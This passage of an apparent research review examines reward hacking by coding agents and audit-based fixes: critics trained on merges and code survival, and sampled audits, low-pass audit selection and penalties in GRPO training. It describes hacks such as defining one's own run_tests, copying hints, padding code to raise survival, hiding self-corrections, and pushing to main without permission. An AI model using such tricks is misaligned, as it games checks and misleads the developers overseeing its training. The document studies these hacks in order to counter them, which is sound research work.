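The benchmark runs came from SWE-Gym, whose faulty tests may have contributed to the poor scores in the first row. In the other rows, the critics in the merging column learned from merges and those in the survival column from survival.

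Wang and colleagues conclude from the two figures in the bottom row that survival is the better training signal, but this evidence is thin. Each critic predicted a different outcome on a different number of test segments, and survival may simply be easier to predict. Without the features, the two scores were almost equal. The 0.69 also depends on the strictest version of the survival label. With the other two versions, critics that used the features scored 0.54 and 0.51, little better than chance.

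The features helped more when the critics had to choose among patches. The researchers took 148 problems from SWE-bench Verified that agents had solved in some of eight attempts but not all. An attempt picked at random passed 57.9% of the time. The benchmark-trained critic's picks passed 45.6% of the time, and the survival critic's passed 63.6% without features and 73.8% with them. The merge critic with features reached 72.1%, even though it was poor at predicting merges. The accuracy of the critic without features also seemed to depend on which model had written the patches. When choosing among four attempts, it was 7 points better than chance for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 8 points worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Patches counted as correct if they passed the tests, so the experiment can't show whether the critics would have chosen code that maintainers prefer.

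Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a coding agent on selected segments. The agent solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified before this training and 46.2% after training on randomly chosen segments. Training on segments that the critic scored highly raised the score to 47.8%, a gain of only six problems out of 500, while training on segments whose code had survived in full raised it to 50.4%. Observed outcomes were therefore a better filter than the critic's predictions of them, although few segments have an observed outcome.

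### Why merging and survival are not audits

Merging and survival are realised outcomes. They record what people did with the code, but a maintainer who merges a change may not have checked everything an auditor would.

*Who Finishes the Job* (Barnett, 2026) examined whether 6,774 merged changes by five coding agents later needed fixing. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for 5,044 changes by people in the same projects over the same period. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, for instance, about 15% of the agents' changes would. Code survival doesn't measure these later fixes either, because it only compares the agent's lines with the merged version, so a segment with a survival of 1 can still contain a bug that someone fixes the following week.

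Many projects also check contributions lightly. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. About a quarter had no check for code written with AI, and three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions. When a maintainer relies on a tool's summary of a change, using the merge decision as a training label means using a partly automated judgment.

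Good work can also go unmerged. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined proposed changes that maintainers had dismissed as low-quality AI output. They gave no reason for most of these dismissals, and the reasons they gave for the rest ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. A foresight model trained on such decisions could learn to rate code highly for not looking machine-written, whether or not it works.

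Outcome labels can also miss forbidden methods. In the OpenHands data, segments in which the agent took risky steps without permission, such as pushing code straight to a project's main branch, had a success rate 5 points higher than other segments. Segments with unrequested additions had a rate 4 points higher. These are correlations, and users may give agents riskier work on projects where they merge more. But a critic fitted to the outcomes can learn the correlation whatever its cause, much as the loan agent learned to use nationality. An auditor who regards acting without permission as a failure would label those segments differently.

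### How an agent could game these outcomes

Wang and colleagues did not use their critic as a reward in reinforcement learning. They warn that relying on its scores alone could lead to reward hacking, and recommend that people check the results. We therefore have to reason from how the labels work to predict how an agent would exploit merging and survival.

To get more changes merged, an agent could write code that reviewers accept without understanding it. Carter (2026), in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, says that reviewers increasingly face submissions that look clean at first but lack proper testing or were written without an understanding of the wider system. In the same Linux Foundation survey, 64% of maintainers on large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. A tired reviewer may approve a long, tidy patch with a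 confident description because finding its faults would take hours. If enough such patches are merged, a foresight model fitted to merges will give a high value to the early steps that produce them, such as spreading a small change over many files.

An agent can raise its survival score by padding its code. Suppose it writes 50 lines of essential logic and 150 lines of routine set-up code, and the user rewrites all 50 essential lines but leaves the rest alone. Survival is 0.75, which counts as a success if the threshold is 0.5. The strictest label avoids this by counting a segment as a failure if even one line is rewritten, but it rewards an agent for committing only code that nobody will want to touch. An agent could also make its code hard to remove by having other parts of the program depend on it early on.

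Survival labels can discourage an agent from correcting itself. If the agent notices a mistake in an earlier segment and replaces the faulty lines, that segment's survival falls, whereas it stays at 1 if the agent says nothing and the user doesn't notice. A critic fitted to these labels would tend to score a segment with a hidden mistake above one that the agent later repaired.

An auditor could remove this incentive by judging whether the code works and counting the agent's own repairs in its favour. The auditor would need to run the code and read the agent's record of how it was produced. For merged changes, the auditor could also wait and look for later fixes. Barnett did this with human annotators and a language model, which agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Waiting would expose some bugs that nobody could see at the time of the merge, but by the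 time of the verdict, the agent that wrote the code would probably have been replaced.

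## Auditing a fraction of accepted answers during training

Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't, in general, find the hacks by studying the automated verdicts more closely, so they need audits. They then test a way of training on a sample of audits.

### Two truths that fit the same record

The proof assumes that developers have a record of every prompt, response and verdict from training, along with the agent's parameters and anything computed from them. The record doesn't include whether each response is actually correct. As before, $R$ is the checker's verdict, $C$ is whether the response is actually correct, and the checker never rejects a correct response.

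Take any possible truth $C_1$ under which some accepted responses are correct and others are hacks, and define another:

$$C_2=R-C_1$$

For rejected responses both are 0. For accepted responses $C_2=1-C_1$, so every correct response becomes a hack and every hack becomes correct.

Suppose the same training runs twice with the same random choices, once in a world where $C_1$ is true and once in a world where $C_2$ is. The agent starts out identical, so it writes the same first response. The checker returns the same verdict because $R$ is the same in both worlds, so the training procedure makes the same update, and every later step matches too. Any method that uses only the record must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. If it labels a particular accepted response correct, it is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of error in the two worlds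 add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more.

The invented figures for the triangle problem illustrate this for a foresight model. $C_1$ is the truth assumed earlier, and $C_2$ swaps the correct programs and the hacks.

| First action | Accepted | Correct under $C_1$ | Correct under $C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Trivial tests | 95% | 20% | 75% |

A model fitted to the verdicts predicts 0.60 and 0.95 in both worlds. Thorough tests are the better choice in one world and trivial tests in the other, so no rule that chooses between them using only the verdicts is right in both.

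The argument also applies to attempts to reduce hacking without identifying individual hacks. An update that makes hacks rarer in one world makes correct responses rarer in the other. Developers often penalise an agent for moving far from its starting policy, measured by the KL divergence $K$ between the two policies. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of a hack stays within $\sqrt{K/2}$ of its starting value, so at $K=0.02$ it can change by at most 10 percentage points. The penalty limits how much hacking can grow, but it gives the agent no incentive to hack less.

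Anyone who knows what an isosceles triangle is would reject $C_2$, under which careful programs are wrong and lazy ones are right. The proof concerns methods that use the record alone, and the paper doesn't claim that every monitor fails on every task. A language model judge has knowledge of the task that isn't in the record, which may be enough to rule out many candidate truths. An audit rules out every candidate that is inconsistent with its verdict on the audited response.

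Audits can also show how often a checker is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) audited samples of accepted and rejected mathematics answers to estimate the checker's two error rates, then used those rates to correct the training. It needed both samples because rejected answers can't show how often the checker accepts wrong ones. A small model trained this way solved 18.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 16.4% when trained directly on the checker's verdicts. But an error rate measures only how many accepted answers are wrong, so it describes scattered mistakes better than it describes an agent that has found one trick and uses it repeatedly.

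### Turning audits into a correction

An automated reward gives hacks and correct responses the same credit, but training does not keep the two in balance. In Moya and colleagues' simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, one correct, one a hack and one that the checker rejects, and the agent has a separate adjustable score for each. Let $p_C$ and $p_H$ be the probabilities of the correct response and the hack, and let $p=p_C+p_H$ be the probability of acceptance. Under ordinary training,

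$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_C}=(1-p)(p_H-p_C)$$

Whichever accepted response is already more common increases its lead, because the agent produces it more often and so receives more reward for it. Larger networks may not follow this equation, since their responses share parameters, but the starting share of hacks still mattered in simulations with shared parameters. When 10% of accepted responses were hacks at the start, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

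Ordinary training moves the agent's parameters along $\nabla p$, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. If audits reveal $\nabla p_H$, the direction in which hacking rises fastest, the obvious remedy is to push the other way. However, hacks and correct responses often have a lot in common, such as the required format, and pushing against one can suppress both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of $\nabla p_H$ that lies along $\nabla p$:

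$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_H-\frac{\nabla p\cdot\nabla p_H}{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^{2}}\,\nabla p\right)$$

They add this projected audit correction, $u$, to the ordinary update, scaled by $\lambda$. Because $u$ is perpendicular to $\nabla p$, a very small step along it leaves the probability of acceptance unchanged. Every accepted response here is either correct or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

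An invented agent with two parameters shows the difference. Let $\nabla p_C=(2,-1)$ and $\nabla p_H=(2,1)$, so $\nabla p=(4,0)$. The table gives each probability's rate of change when $\lambda=1$.

| Update | Hacks | Correct | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, $(4,0)$ | +8 | +8 | +16 |
| Push against hacks, $(-2,-1)$ | −5 | −3 | −8 |
| Projected correction, $(0,-1)$ | −1 | +1 | 0 |

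Pushing directly against hacks also suppresses correct responses. The projected correction doesn't, but it is weak and must offset the +8 from ordinary training, so hacks become rarer only when $\lambda$ exceeds 8. With $\lambda=10$, the combined rates are −2 for hacks and +18 for correct responses.

The guarantee depends on the checker accepting all correct work. If it rejects some, as tests for coding agents often do, total correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer, because the correct responses it rejects may also become rarer.

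Developers have to estimate $\nabla p_H$ from a sample. Moya and colleagues give every accepted response a known chance of an audit and use inverse-probability weighting, so each hack they find also represents hacks they didn't audit. The estimate is right on average, but a low audit rate makes it noisy, so a single correction may fail to reduce hacking.

### Copying the hint

To try this on a language model, the researchers built a task with an easy hack and a known correct answer. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 122112122121. The checker compares only the last two digits. The prompt also includes a hint, such as 221121221121, whose last pair is right but some of whose earlier digits are wrong. An agent can therefore pass by copying the hint.

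The agent was Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker rejects. They then trained it for 20 rounds of 16 responses and repeated each condition five times. The table gives average results on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
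| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, auditing all accepted answers | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, auditing half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Correction, auditing a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Ordinary training looks completely successful when judged by acceptance. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them, and correctness was two points lower. Results varied enough between runs that the lower score for auditing half is probably due to chance.

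The projection contributed less than the audits. Without it, the correction finished with 98.4% correctness when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 96.1% when they audited a quarter of them. The projected version improved faster, reaching 85.0% correctness after five rounds of full auditing, compared with 65.6% for the unprojected version.

Two features of the experiment help small audit samples work. Almost every hack is a copied hint, so discouraging the copies that the audits find probably discourages the rest. A coding agent with many unrelated tricks would need audits that covered each of them. The researchers also made every correction at least as large as the ordinary update it accompanied, which helps the correction outweigh the pressure towards hacking.

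### Which accepted answers to audit

Moya and colleagues chose answers for audit at random. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the same number of audits would do more good if the answers were chosen differently. That depends on the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the digit experiment also used.

In GRPO, the agent writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, and training compares the reward $r_i$ for each with the group's average $\bar r$:

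$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The rewards of the other responses in the group give an estimate of the expected reward on that prompt, which a value model would otherwise provide.

If $k$ of the $K$ responses pass and the rest all receive the same lower reward, the advantage of each pass is

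$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

In a group of 16 responses, a single passing response has an advantage of 3.75. The advantage of each passing response falls to 1.68 when four pass, 0.56 when twelve pass, and zero when all 16 pass. A hack therefore gains most when few other responses in its group pass. Auditing a group takes one label per accepted response, so each label removes the most reinforcement in groups with few passes.

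Li and colleagues' rule, low-pass budgeted audits, follows from this. They sort the groups in each batch by number of passes, then audit every pass in one group after another, starting with the group that has the fewest, until they have used the budget. For example, five groups with 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12 passes have 24 in total, so an audit rate of one third allows eight audits. The first three groups use seven. The fourth group needs five but only one is left, so the rule audits the whole group with a probability of one in five, which keeps to the budget on average.

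The paper proves that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks, but only among rules that audit whole groups, choose them by number of passes alone, and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof also assumes that the value of a label doesn't rise with the number of passes, which can fail if most hacks are in groups where nearly everything passes.

### Random and targeted audits on the same budget

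Li and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks in which an agent had already begun to hack. The LeetCode task comes from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which introduces three environments where Qwen3-4B learns to hack. The agent solves programming problems and can pass by defining its own `run_tests` function, which the grader then runs. The full set of tests for each problem served as the audit.

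In the other task, Countdown-Code, the agent (Qwen2.5-3B) must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes both a solution file and a test file, and the usual hack is to replace the target in the solution file with the value of its expression. A program audited answers by checking the expression against the original numbers and target.

Training lasted 40 steps, and about a quarter of the responses were hacks at the start. The audit rate was 33% of accepted answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. All the rules in the table gave caught hacks the same penalty. Ranges cover three runs, and single values come from one run.

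| Task and audit rule | Hacks in the last ten steps | Audited labels used |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, no audits | 53.4% | 0 |
| LeetCode, random groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| LeetCode, groups with fewest passes | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Countdown-Code, random groups | 50.1% | 2,368 |
| Countdown-Code, groups with fewest passes | 0.1% | 1,403 |

In LeetCode, auditing single answers at random did no better than auditing random groups, leaving hacks at 45.6% to 55.8%. The targeted audits removed most hacking within about ten steps. They used fewer labels because the budget was a share of accepted answers, and fewer answers were accepted once the hacks had gone.

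Targeting also found more hacks per label. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of the labels from the low-pass rule were for hacks, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. This is plausible because few honest attempts succeed on hard problems, so a pass is more likely to be a hack.

In LeetCode, the low-pass rule still suppressed hacking in both runs when 20% of accepted answers were audited. At 10% it failed in both runs, with hacks at 40% and 45%, because too many hacks went unaudited.

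Less hacking did not always lead to more correct answers. On new Countdown-Code problems, the agent trained with targeted audits had an accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher than the agent trained with random audits. On new LeetCode problems, the researchers found no difference in accuracy, even though about half or more of the randomly audited agents' answers were hacks. Those agents seem to have hacked problems they would otherwise have failed.

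### Failure or penalty

After finding a hack, developers must decide what reward to give it. The natural choice is the reward for an ordinary failure. In LeetCode, a passing program received 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. The table shows a group with four hacks and twelve failures.

| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5, not audited | +1.68 | −0.56 |
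| 0.5, same as a failure | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5, penalty | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Suppose a group of 16 answers contains only caught hacks and failures. If both earn the same reward, the agent learns nothing from the group, so the audit stops reinforcing the hack but doesn't discourage it. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward as far below a failure's as a pass's is above it. If a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, a caught hack earns $2b-a$, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group.

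Penalizing caught hacks, rather than scoring them the same as failures, mattered as much as the targeting. In single LeetCode runs, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. Without the penalty, 46.4% of the final responses were hacks, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the penalty, 0.04% were hacks. Even auditing every accepted program did not reliably work without the penalty, and three runs ended with 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% hacks. With the penalty, no hacks remained in any of the three.

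Some correct programs still define `run_tests`, which helps explain why failure rewards fell short. Such a program passes the full tests and keeps its reward, so the agent keeps the habit of defining `run_tests`, which produces hacks whenever its solution is wrong. In the last ten steps of training with random group audits, 84% to 95% of all programs defined their own tests, compared with fewer than 0.4% under the low-pass rule.

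### Accuracy lost to noisy weighting

The low-pass rule is biased because it misses hacks in groups where many answers pass. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this bias by auditing at random and enlarging the correction for each caught hack to make up for the answers not audited. In Countdown-Code, where the penalty was −0.8 and the researchers left 72% of accepted answers unaudited, the weighting lowered a caught hack's reward to −5.94.

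The average update is then the same as with a full audit, provided the advantages aren't divided by $\sigma$. Hacking fell below 1% in all three runs, but accuracy on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with the low-pass rule. Another unbiased method, which weights the correction to a whole group's advantages, ended 8.0 to 11.5 points lower.

A full audit makes the update that the unbiased methods aim for on average. Its accuracy was within about two points of the low-pass rule's, which used 28% as many labels. The unbiased methods therefore lost accuracy because of the randomness of their estimates and how they allocated their audits, not because of their target. When the researchers gave groups with few passes a higher chance of an audit, the group method's accuracy rose by 6.8 points in the one run they tried.

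The loss may be specific to Countdown-Code. On LeetCode, the unbiased group method was about as accurate as the low-pass rule, but accuracy there hardly changed even when hacking was widespread, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

Dividing by $\sigma$ causes a separate problem. If a group contains four hacks and four failures and the audit catches one hack, that hack's reward of −5.94 lowers the group's mean and increases its standard deviation. The caught hack then gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks each get +0.59. In a single run with this division, the weighted method left hacking at 19.1%.

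### Where the two studies disagree

Li and colleagues also tried Moya and colleagues' projected correction in Countdown-Code. Hacks rose to 64.8% of responses, compared with 15.2% without the projection. The researchers had adapted the method because the original version ruined the agent within one step when training adjusted all the model's parameters. They report a single run. They point out that the method leaves the automated reward in place, so every ordinary update continues to reinforce hacks. The success on the digit task may therefore depend on that task's single, simple hack or on the gentler training used there, which adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

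The theory behind the low-pass rule also has limits. The researchers calculated the total advantage that each method would leave on hacks at the start of training, and used its sign to predict whether hacking would disappear. The sign is a useful guide, since the prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered it in advance. But the size of the total doesn't show which of two methods is better. A more elaborate rule pushed the total lower than the low-pass rule did, yet ended training with 47.8% hacks, compared with 31.3% for the low-pass rule.

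Both studies assume that every audit is correct, but an audit that consistently misses some kind of bad answer could steer the agent towards giving it. Both also used cheap programs as audits in place of an expensive review. The largest model had four billion parameters, training was short, and Li and colleagues did not test whether hacking returns later.

### What carries over to a foresight model

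Neither study trains a foresight model. Both use audits to correct the agent's own updates, so the lessons here are inferences.

The penalty should not carry over to the foresight model. GRPO needs it because treating a hack as a failure can leave every answer in a group with zero advantage. Cross-entropy fitting doesn't compare answers within a group, and relabelling a hack as a failure already reverses the push on the model's prediction. If the model predicts $p$ and the label is $y$, fitting pushes the log-odds of its prediction in proportion to $y-p$. At a prediction of 0.95, the push is proportional to 0.05 upward if the hack is labelled 1 and 0.95 downward if it is labelled 0.

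Penalizing hacks more than ordinary failures would distort the probabilities. With labels of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the penalty $2b-a$ becomes −1. In a hypothetical case, one action leads to correct work in 50% of runs and hacks in 20%, while another leads to correct work in 35% and never to a hack. If hacks are labeled as failures, the actions' values are their true chances of success, 0.50 and 0.35. With the penalty, the average labels are 0.30 and 0.35, so the ranking flips and the first action's value is no longer a probability of success. An overseer who considers hacks worse than failures can use Heath's formula from the gridworld instead.

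Correcting only the hacks that the audits catch is not enough. In the triangle example, trivial tests have an automated value of 0.95, of which 0.75 is leakage. If developers audit a random share $\rho$ of accepted runs, relabel the hacks they find, and leave everything else alone, the value becomes

$$0.95-0.75\rho$$

An audit rate of one third lowers it to 0.70, still above the 0.60 for thorough tests. The ranking becomes correct only when developers audit more than 47% of accepted runs. At lower rates, developers have to give the audited runs extra weight so that they also represent the unaudited ones.

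The noise from such weighting may do less harm here than it did in Countdown-Code. An agent's next responses depend on each noisy update, while a foresight model can average over a large, fixed collection of weighted labels before anyone uses its predictions. The noise would still matter for rare actions with few audits.

The best runs to audit may also differ for a foresight model. The low-pass rule works because GRPO reinforces a lone hack so strongly, whereas a foresight model gives each run the same weight however many others passed. If developers grouped runs by their first action, about 15 of 16 runs that began with trivial tests would pass, compared with about 10 of 16 that began with thorough tests. The low-pass rule would audit the thorough group first, which contains no hacks. A foresight model needs audits where leakage is large or uncertain enough to change which action looks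 best. Li and colleagues mention a related contrast with work by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, who aimed to estimate the training signal accurately on fixed runs by coding agents and favoured groups with more passes.

The LeetCode results also show a limit of relabelling. Li and colleagues compared their trained agents on the hardest third of 353 new problems. The last two columns of the table show the average values that a foresight model would learn from each kind of label, calculated from those results.

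| Audits during the agent's training | Programs defining `run_tests` | Correct | Hacks | Value from automated labels | Value from audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 94.0% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Groups with fewest passes | 0.2% | 60.4% | 0.04% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The comparison is rough because the agents differ, but it suggests that audited labels would remove the apparent benefit of defining `run_tests`, a setup action, without giving the agent a reason to avoid it, since the agents that did it were correct just as often. To value this action below honest work, the auditor would have to treat replacing the tests as forbidden and label the run a failure even when the program is right.

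## Correcting many automated labels with a few audits, and what the audits cost

Li and colleagues stopped the hacking in LeetCode by auditing 20% to 33% of accepted answers, which is practical when a program does the auditing. Developers who need people to read the work may have to use far fewer audits.

Suppose the developers want to fit a foresight model to 100,000 runs by the agent that writes either thorough or trivial tests. An automated check has labelled every run, and the developers can afford to audit 2,000 of them chosen at random, so each run has a 2% chance of being audited. As before, thorough tests have an automated value and a true value of 0.60. Trivial tests have an automated value of 0.95 but a true value of 0.20, because 75% of trivial-test runs end in a hack. In this example, the auditors never make a mistake and the check never rejects a correct program.

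The results depend on how often the agent takes each action. In one version of the case, half the runs start with trivial tests. In the other, only 1,000 of the 100,000 do, as might happen early in training, before the agent has learned that trivial tests earn reward.

### The price of an audit

The cost of a set of audits is the product of the number of audits, the number of reviewers per audit, the hours per reviewer and the hourly pay. The number of reviewers can matter as much as the pay. OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified, for example, used at least three engineers per problem.

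The review times and the pay of $90 an hour in this table are assumptions, not published figures.

| Assumed review time | One audit | 2,000 audits | 2,000 audits, three reviewers each | All 100,000 runs, one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $7.50 | $15,000 | $45,000 | $750,000 |
| 20 minutes | $30 | $60,000 | $180,000 | $3 million |
| 60 minutes | $90 | $180,000 | $540,000 | $9 million |

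Five minutes may be enough to audit a program about triangles. A patch to a large project, or a decision whose method the auditor has to reconstruct, could easily take an hour. The calculations below use the middle row.

Automated labels cost much less than audits. *JudgeLM* (2023), a project that trained language models to grade answers, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each. Even at that three-year-old price, a $30 audit cost as much as 750 automated judgements.

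The price per audit also doesn't show how much developers learn from each one. If the two actions are equally common, 2,000 random audits should find about 750 hacks, at $80 per hack. If trivial tests are rare, the same number of audits should find about 15, at $4,000 per hack.

### One error rate for all the data

The simplest correction uses the audits to measure how often the check is wrong, then adjusts every label by the same rule. Let $\rho_0$ be the share of wrong programs that the check accepts and $\rho_1$ the share of correct programs that it rejects. The corrected label in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* is

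$$\hat R=\frac{R-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

If every wrong program has the same chance $\rho_0$ of passing, the automated labels of wrong programs average $\rho_0$, which the formula turns into 0. The labels of correct programs average $1-\rho_1$, which it turns into 1. Epidemiologists use the same calculation, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to correct the share of positive results from an imperfect medical test.

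When the two actions are equally common, the agent writes 60,000 wrong programs and the check accepts 37,500 of them, so $\rho_0$ is 0.625. No correct program fails, so $\rho_1$ is 0. The corrected values are

$$\frac{0.60-0.625}{0.375}\approx-0.07\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.95-0.625}{0.375}\approx0.87$$

for thorough and trivial tests respectively. Their average is 0.40, which is exactly the agent's true success rate. But the value for thorough tests is now an impossible probability, and the lead of trivial tests has grown from 0.35 to 0.93.

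When only 1 run in 100 starts with trivial tests, the agent writes 40,400 wrong programs and the check accepts 750, so $\rho_0$ is about 0.019. The corrected values are 0.59 and 0.95, almost the same as before the correction. The average is again correct, at 0.596.

A more accurate error rate wouldn't help, because the formula subtracts one number from every automated value and divides the result by another. As long as the divisor is positive, this can change the size of the differences between actions but not their order. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards* describes a related problem in GRPO, where turning rewards into advantages within each group cancels the correction, so the researchers had to insert the corrected numbers after that step.

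The method fails because it assumes that every wrong program is equally likely to pass. The researchers acknowledge this assumption and say that when it is false, the formula corrects only for an average error rate. Here a wrong program has zero chance of passing after thorough tests and a 94% chance after trivial ones. Any real setup action will produce a similar pattern.

The same mistake can reverse a comparison between two language models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J$, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had an estimated $J$ of 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison on these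 questions, using one correction for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In simulations with a poor judge whose quality differed greatly between models, the shared correction did worse than no correction.

Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing a correction. This requires auditing both models, which reduces the savings from sharing.

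### A separate error rate for each action

Developers could instead estimate the error rate after each action. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluation, and one version of its method lets a judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates from a small set of human labels and uses a statistical test that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

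In the planning case, the check accepts 75 of every 80 wrong programs that follow trivial tests, so $\rho_0=0.9375$. The corrected value for trivial tests is then $(0.95-0.9375)/0.0625=0.20$, which is the right value.

For trivial tests, the formula's denominator, Youden's $J$, is so small that a single audit can change the corrected value a lot. If trivial tests are rare, about 20 of the random audits will fall on them, and about 16 of those 20 programs will be wrong. If 15 of the 16 passed the check, the corrected value is 0.20, but if 14 passed, it is 0.60, the same as for thorough tests. If all 16 passed, which happens about one time in three, the formula divides by zero. Fiedler notes that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to $1/J^2$, which is 256 for trivial tests.

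A foresight model needs the share of all runs after an action that end in a hack. The leakage is that share, so there is no need to divide it by the error rate to find how often wrong programs pass.

### Labels that are right on average

Another way to use the audits is to correct each label separately. Let $f$ be the automated label of a run and $C$ its audited label. Let $a$ be 1 if developers audited the run and 0 if they didn't, and let $p$ be the probability with which they chose it. The corrected label is

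$$y=f+\frac{a}{p}\,(C-f)$$

An unaudited run keeps its automated label. For an audited run, the formula multiplies the difference between the audited and automated labels by $1/p$, where $p$ is the audit rate. If the rate is 2%, each audited run represents 50 runs, so the multiplier is 50.

| Run | Label if not audited | Label if audited, $p=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Hack | 1 | −49 |
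| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Correct but rejected | 0 | 50 |

The last row doesn't occur in this example, but the formula would handle it too.

A label of −49 looks absurd, but it is what makes the average right. Before the developers draw the audits, a hack has a 98% chance of the label 1 and a 2% chance of −49, so its expected label is $0.98-0.98=0$. More generally,

$$E[y]=(1-p)\,f+p\left(f+\frac{C-f}{p}\right)=C$$

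This holds for each run, so it also holds for the average of any group of runs, such as those that start with trivial tests. It doesn't matter whether the hacks are scattered or concentrated after one action. The single error rate gave the right average only over all 100,000 runs.

The disadvantage is that the average label is noisy. If 1,000 runs start with trivial tests, the check accepts about 950, and the audits should catch about 15 of the 750 hacks. If they catch exactly 15, the average label is $(950-15\times50)/1000=0.20$. Each hack caught lowers the average by 0.05, so catching 11 would give 0.40 and catching 19 would give 0. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 0.19.

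Developers can cut the standard error by about half, to about 0.10, by accounting for how many audits actually fall on trivial-test runs. The label formula assumes exactly 20 do, so if 26 do, the extra hacks they find inflate the estimated rate of hacking. Developers can instead calculate the share of hacks among the trivial-test runs they audited and subtract it from the automated value. If 15 of 20 audited runs are hacks, the result is $0.95-0.75=0.20$, and if 20 of 26 are hacks, it is 0.18. However, this method requires developers to decide which runs to group together, which the label formula does not.

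Either method would almost certainly rank the two actions correctly, because their true values are 0.40 apart. With the label formula, trivial tests would still rank higher only if the audits found six or fewer hacks, which happens less than 1% of the time. Developers need more audits when the values are closer. For an action that leads to hacks in 75% of runs, a standard error of 0.05 takes about $0.75\times0.25/0.05^2=75$ audits, or $2,250 at the assumed price. If developers audit a random 2% of runs, the agent would have to take that action about 3,750 times to yield 75 audits.

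Developers also have to be careful when they fit a model to such labels. For a label of −49 and a prediction $q$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$49\log q-50\log(1-q)$$

which falls without limit as $q$ approaches 0. Averaged over enough similar runs this does no harm, but a large model that can memorise the one audited run could keep lowering its loss there without learning anything about the other trivial-test runs. A safer arrangement uses two models. One learns the automated label from all 100,000 runs, and the other learns from the audited runs alone how often each action leads to a hack. Subtracting the second prediction from the first gives the corrected value, and neither model ever trains on a label outside 0 and 1.

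### How much the automated labels are worth

Statisticians call this family of methods prediction-powered inference, because it uses a few trusted labels to correct many predictions. In the form that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe, the estimate of an average score is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

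where $\tilde s$ is the cheap score, $s$ is the trusted one, and there are $N$ runs with only a cheap score and $n$ with both. For a single action, this amounts to subtracting the hack share among audited runs from the automated value.

A refinement blends this estimate with the plain average of the trusted labels. The blend gives weight $\lambda$ to the corrected estimate and $1-\lambda$ to the plain average, and the best weight is

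$$\lambda^{*}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{\left(1+\frac nN\right)\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

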